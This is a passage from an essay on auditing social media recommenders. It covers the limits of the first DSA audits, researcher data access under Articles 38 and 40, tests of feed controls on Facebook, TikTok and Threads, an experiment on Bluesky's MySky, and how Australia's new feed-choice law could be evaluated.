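Only YouTube's auditor seems to have looked at the system's output. The auditors also applied different standards to the legal requirement that these options be "directly and easily accessible". Pinterest's auditor took this to mean a pop-up and one click, while Snap's was satisfied that all users had the tools. Chapman adds that the auditors don't appear to have used the platforms' own data on users' experiences.

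Even YouTube's check examined what users were shown rather than how they changed. An auditor who wanted to study changes in users could appeal to Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those from the design of their recommenders (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A change in taste isn't on the law's list of such risks, so the auditor would have to connect it with one that is, such as harm to mental well-being. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) found auditors reluctant to assess systemic risks in any meaningful way, especially around recommenders.

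### What researchers can ask for

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Researchers in Europe can therefore pay volunteers to switch to that version, without asking the platform, and use it as a baseline. This version needn't be chronological. A platform could show everyone the most popular videos in their country, so the researchers would have to record what the baseline contains.

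Article 40 lets approved researchers request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. The European Commission set out detailed rules for these requests in a delegated act, and applications opened in October 2025. The act mentions records of what individual users saw and the results of A/B tests, in which platforms give different users different versions of a product. Those results could be very useful because some platforms have kept groups of users on older or simpler feeds for years. Twitter, for example, kept one group on a chronological timeline.

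But access to data doesn't include the power to order an experiment, and if a platform never asked its test groups what they wanted, it has no answers to hand over. Researchers have also struggled to get data that the law entitles them to. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing their access to public data. The Commission can demand more than researchers can, but according to the law firm Freshfields, it may request only what is necessary to monitor compliance and must balance its requests against trade secrets, security and users' privacy.

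In the most credible arrangement, the platform would assign the feeds and log exposure, a university team would hold the probe items and the answers, and an auditor would confirm that the assignment was random. The platform would also have to report every change to its ranking during the study, because Facebook's emergency changes in 2020 altered one side of the comparison halfway through. Neither Article 37 nor Article 40 obliges a platform to take part, so for now the audit would need the platform's consent.

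### Testing whether a control keeps its promise

Platforms increasingly let users say what they want, and auditors could start now on the smaller task of using simulated accounts to check whether feeds follow those requests. On 13 October 2026 Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests in their own words. According to Trattner, Meta says recommendations can change within the same session, but it combines the request with existing signals. It is therefore unclear what Ana's feed would show if she asked for fewer arguments and then watched one to the end.

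Trattner proposes testing such corrections over time, for instance by checking whether a topic that a user has excluded returns before the agreed date. One way to do it is with four sets of accounts that have all been finishing argument clips. Half of them ask Facebook to stop showing arguments, and afterwards half of each group keep finishing the clips while the rest skip them. With invented numbers of argument clips per night, the result might be:

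| Accounts | Before | Night 1 | Night 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then keep finishing | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| Don't ask, keep finishing | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ask, then skip | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Don't ask, start skipping | 12 | 8 | 1 |

For accounts that keep finishing the clips, the request removes ten clips on the first night but only three after two weeks. A feed like this would put Ana's impulses ahead of her instruction, and she is the kind of user who needs the instruction to last. Auditors should also test several wordings of the request, because a language model interprets it.

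The right test depends on what the platform has promised. TikTok says its topic controls don't remove a subject completely, so an auditor can only check for a reduction. On Meta's Threads, a user can make a request of the feed by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo". The request lasts 72 hours, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*, so an auditor could check that the effect appears and that it ends on time. The effect might last longer if the user likes several posts on the requested topic during those three days and the system treats the likes as a lasting interest.

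The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend that users be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that their feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but they inform how the Commission judges compliance with the DSA. To test whether a reset is permanent, an auditor could compare reset accounts with new accounts run under the same behaviour policy. If the old topics come back more often on the reset accounts, the platform has kept some information from before the reset.

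These tests would show whether controls work as described. Trattner adds that they wouldn't show that resets improve mental health or reduce polarization. They also can't help people who never open the settings.

### A feed that researchers can adjust

Researchers who can't get a platform's cooperation could use a feed that outsiders run. MySky, which Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta built for Bluesky, shows its users the whole ranking process and lets them change it. Users have sliders for how much of the feed comes from people they follow, posts those people liked, familiar authors and topics, and popular posts. They can also adjust how much the ranking favours engaging posts, constructive posts and politics. DiResta and Kramer report that it has more than 60,000 daily users.

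MySky could keep the sources the same for everyone and raise the "engaging" slider for a random half of the volunteers, who would agree to leave it alone. This would be a cleaner experiment than switching people between X's two feeds, which differ in both sources and ranking. Two groups of 3,450 would be about 12% of MySky's daily users. If the groups' advance choices diverged, the weight on engagement would be the cause.

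I expect a smaller effect there than on TikTok, and the result would be hard to generalize anyway. People who choose a feed for its sliders presumably care more than most about controlling what they see.

### Australia's choice of feed

Australia may soon supply evidence from a whole country. Under a plan announced in *My feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), platforms must notify new and existing users and ask them to choose a default feed, with or without personal recommendations. Users over 16 get the choice, and nobody is moved to a chronological feed unless they pick it. In September 2026, *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) described the plan more strongly, as a switch to chronological defaults, and suggested that it could be a "trial balloon" for other markets.

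Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the lower house and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The opposition leader has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports a 12-month transition for the wider duty of care and a consultation on the rules for feeds. The experiment hasn't begun, because the minister still has to specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work.

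The rules will also determine the baseline. GeekRadar notes that the second option limits whose posts appear but doesn't specify how the platform orders them. If the rules let platforms rank those posts by predicted engagement, Australians who opt out of recommendations will still have a personalized feed for the audit's purposes.

People who choose one feed differ to begin with from people who choose the other, so comparing the two groups would be a mistake. Comparing Australia before and after the change would include the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime. New Zealand could serve as a rough control, but the two countries have different news and elections.

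Randomizing when users receive the notice would solve much of this problem. Suppose platforms sent it to a random half of users in January and to the rest in July. Until July, the two halves would differ only in whether they had been offered the choice. If 30% of people chose the followed-accounts feed when asked, we could use the earlier formula with 30% in place of 85%. Detecting a shift of 0.1 among those who switch would then take 1,570 ÷ 0.3², or about 17,400 people per group. If only 10% switched, it would take 157,000 per group.

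Those numbers are large for a survey but small for a platform with millions of Australian users, which could put a few binding choices in the app itself. A six-month delay for half the country would be a small sacrifice for the answer, and the minister could write it into the rules while they are still open for comment.
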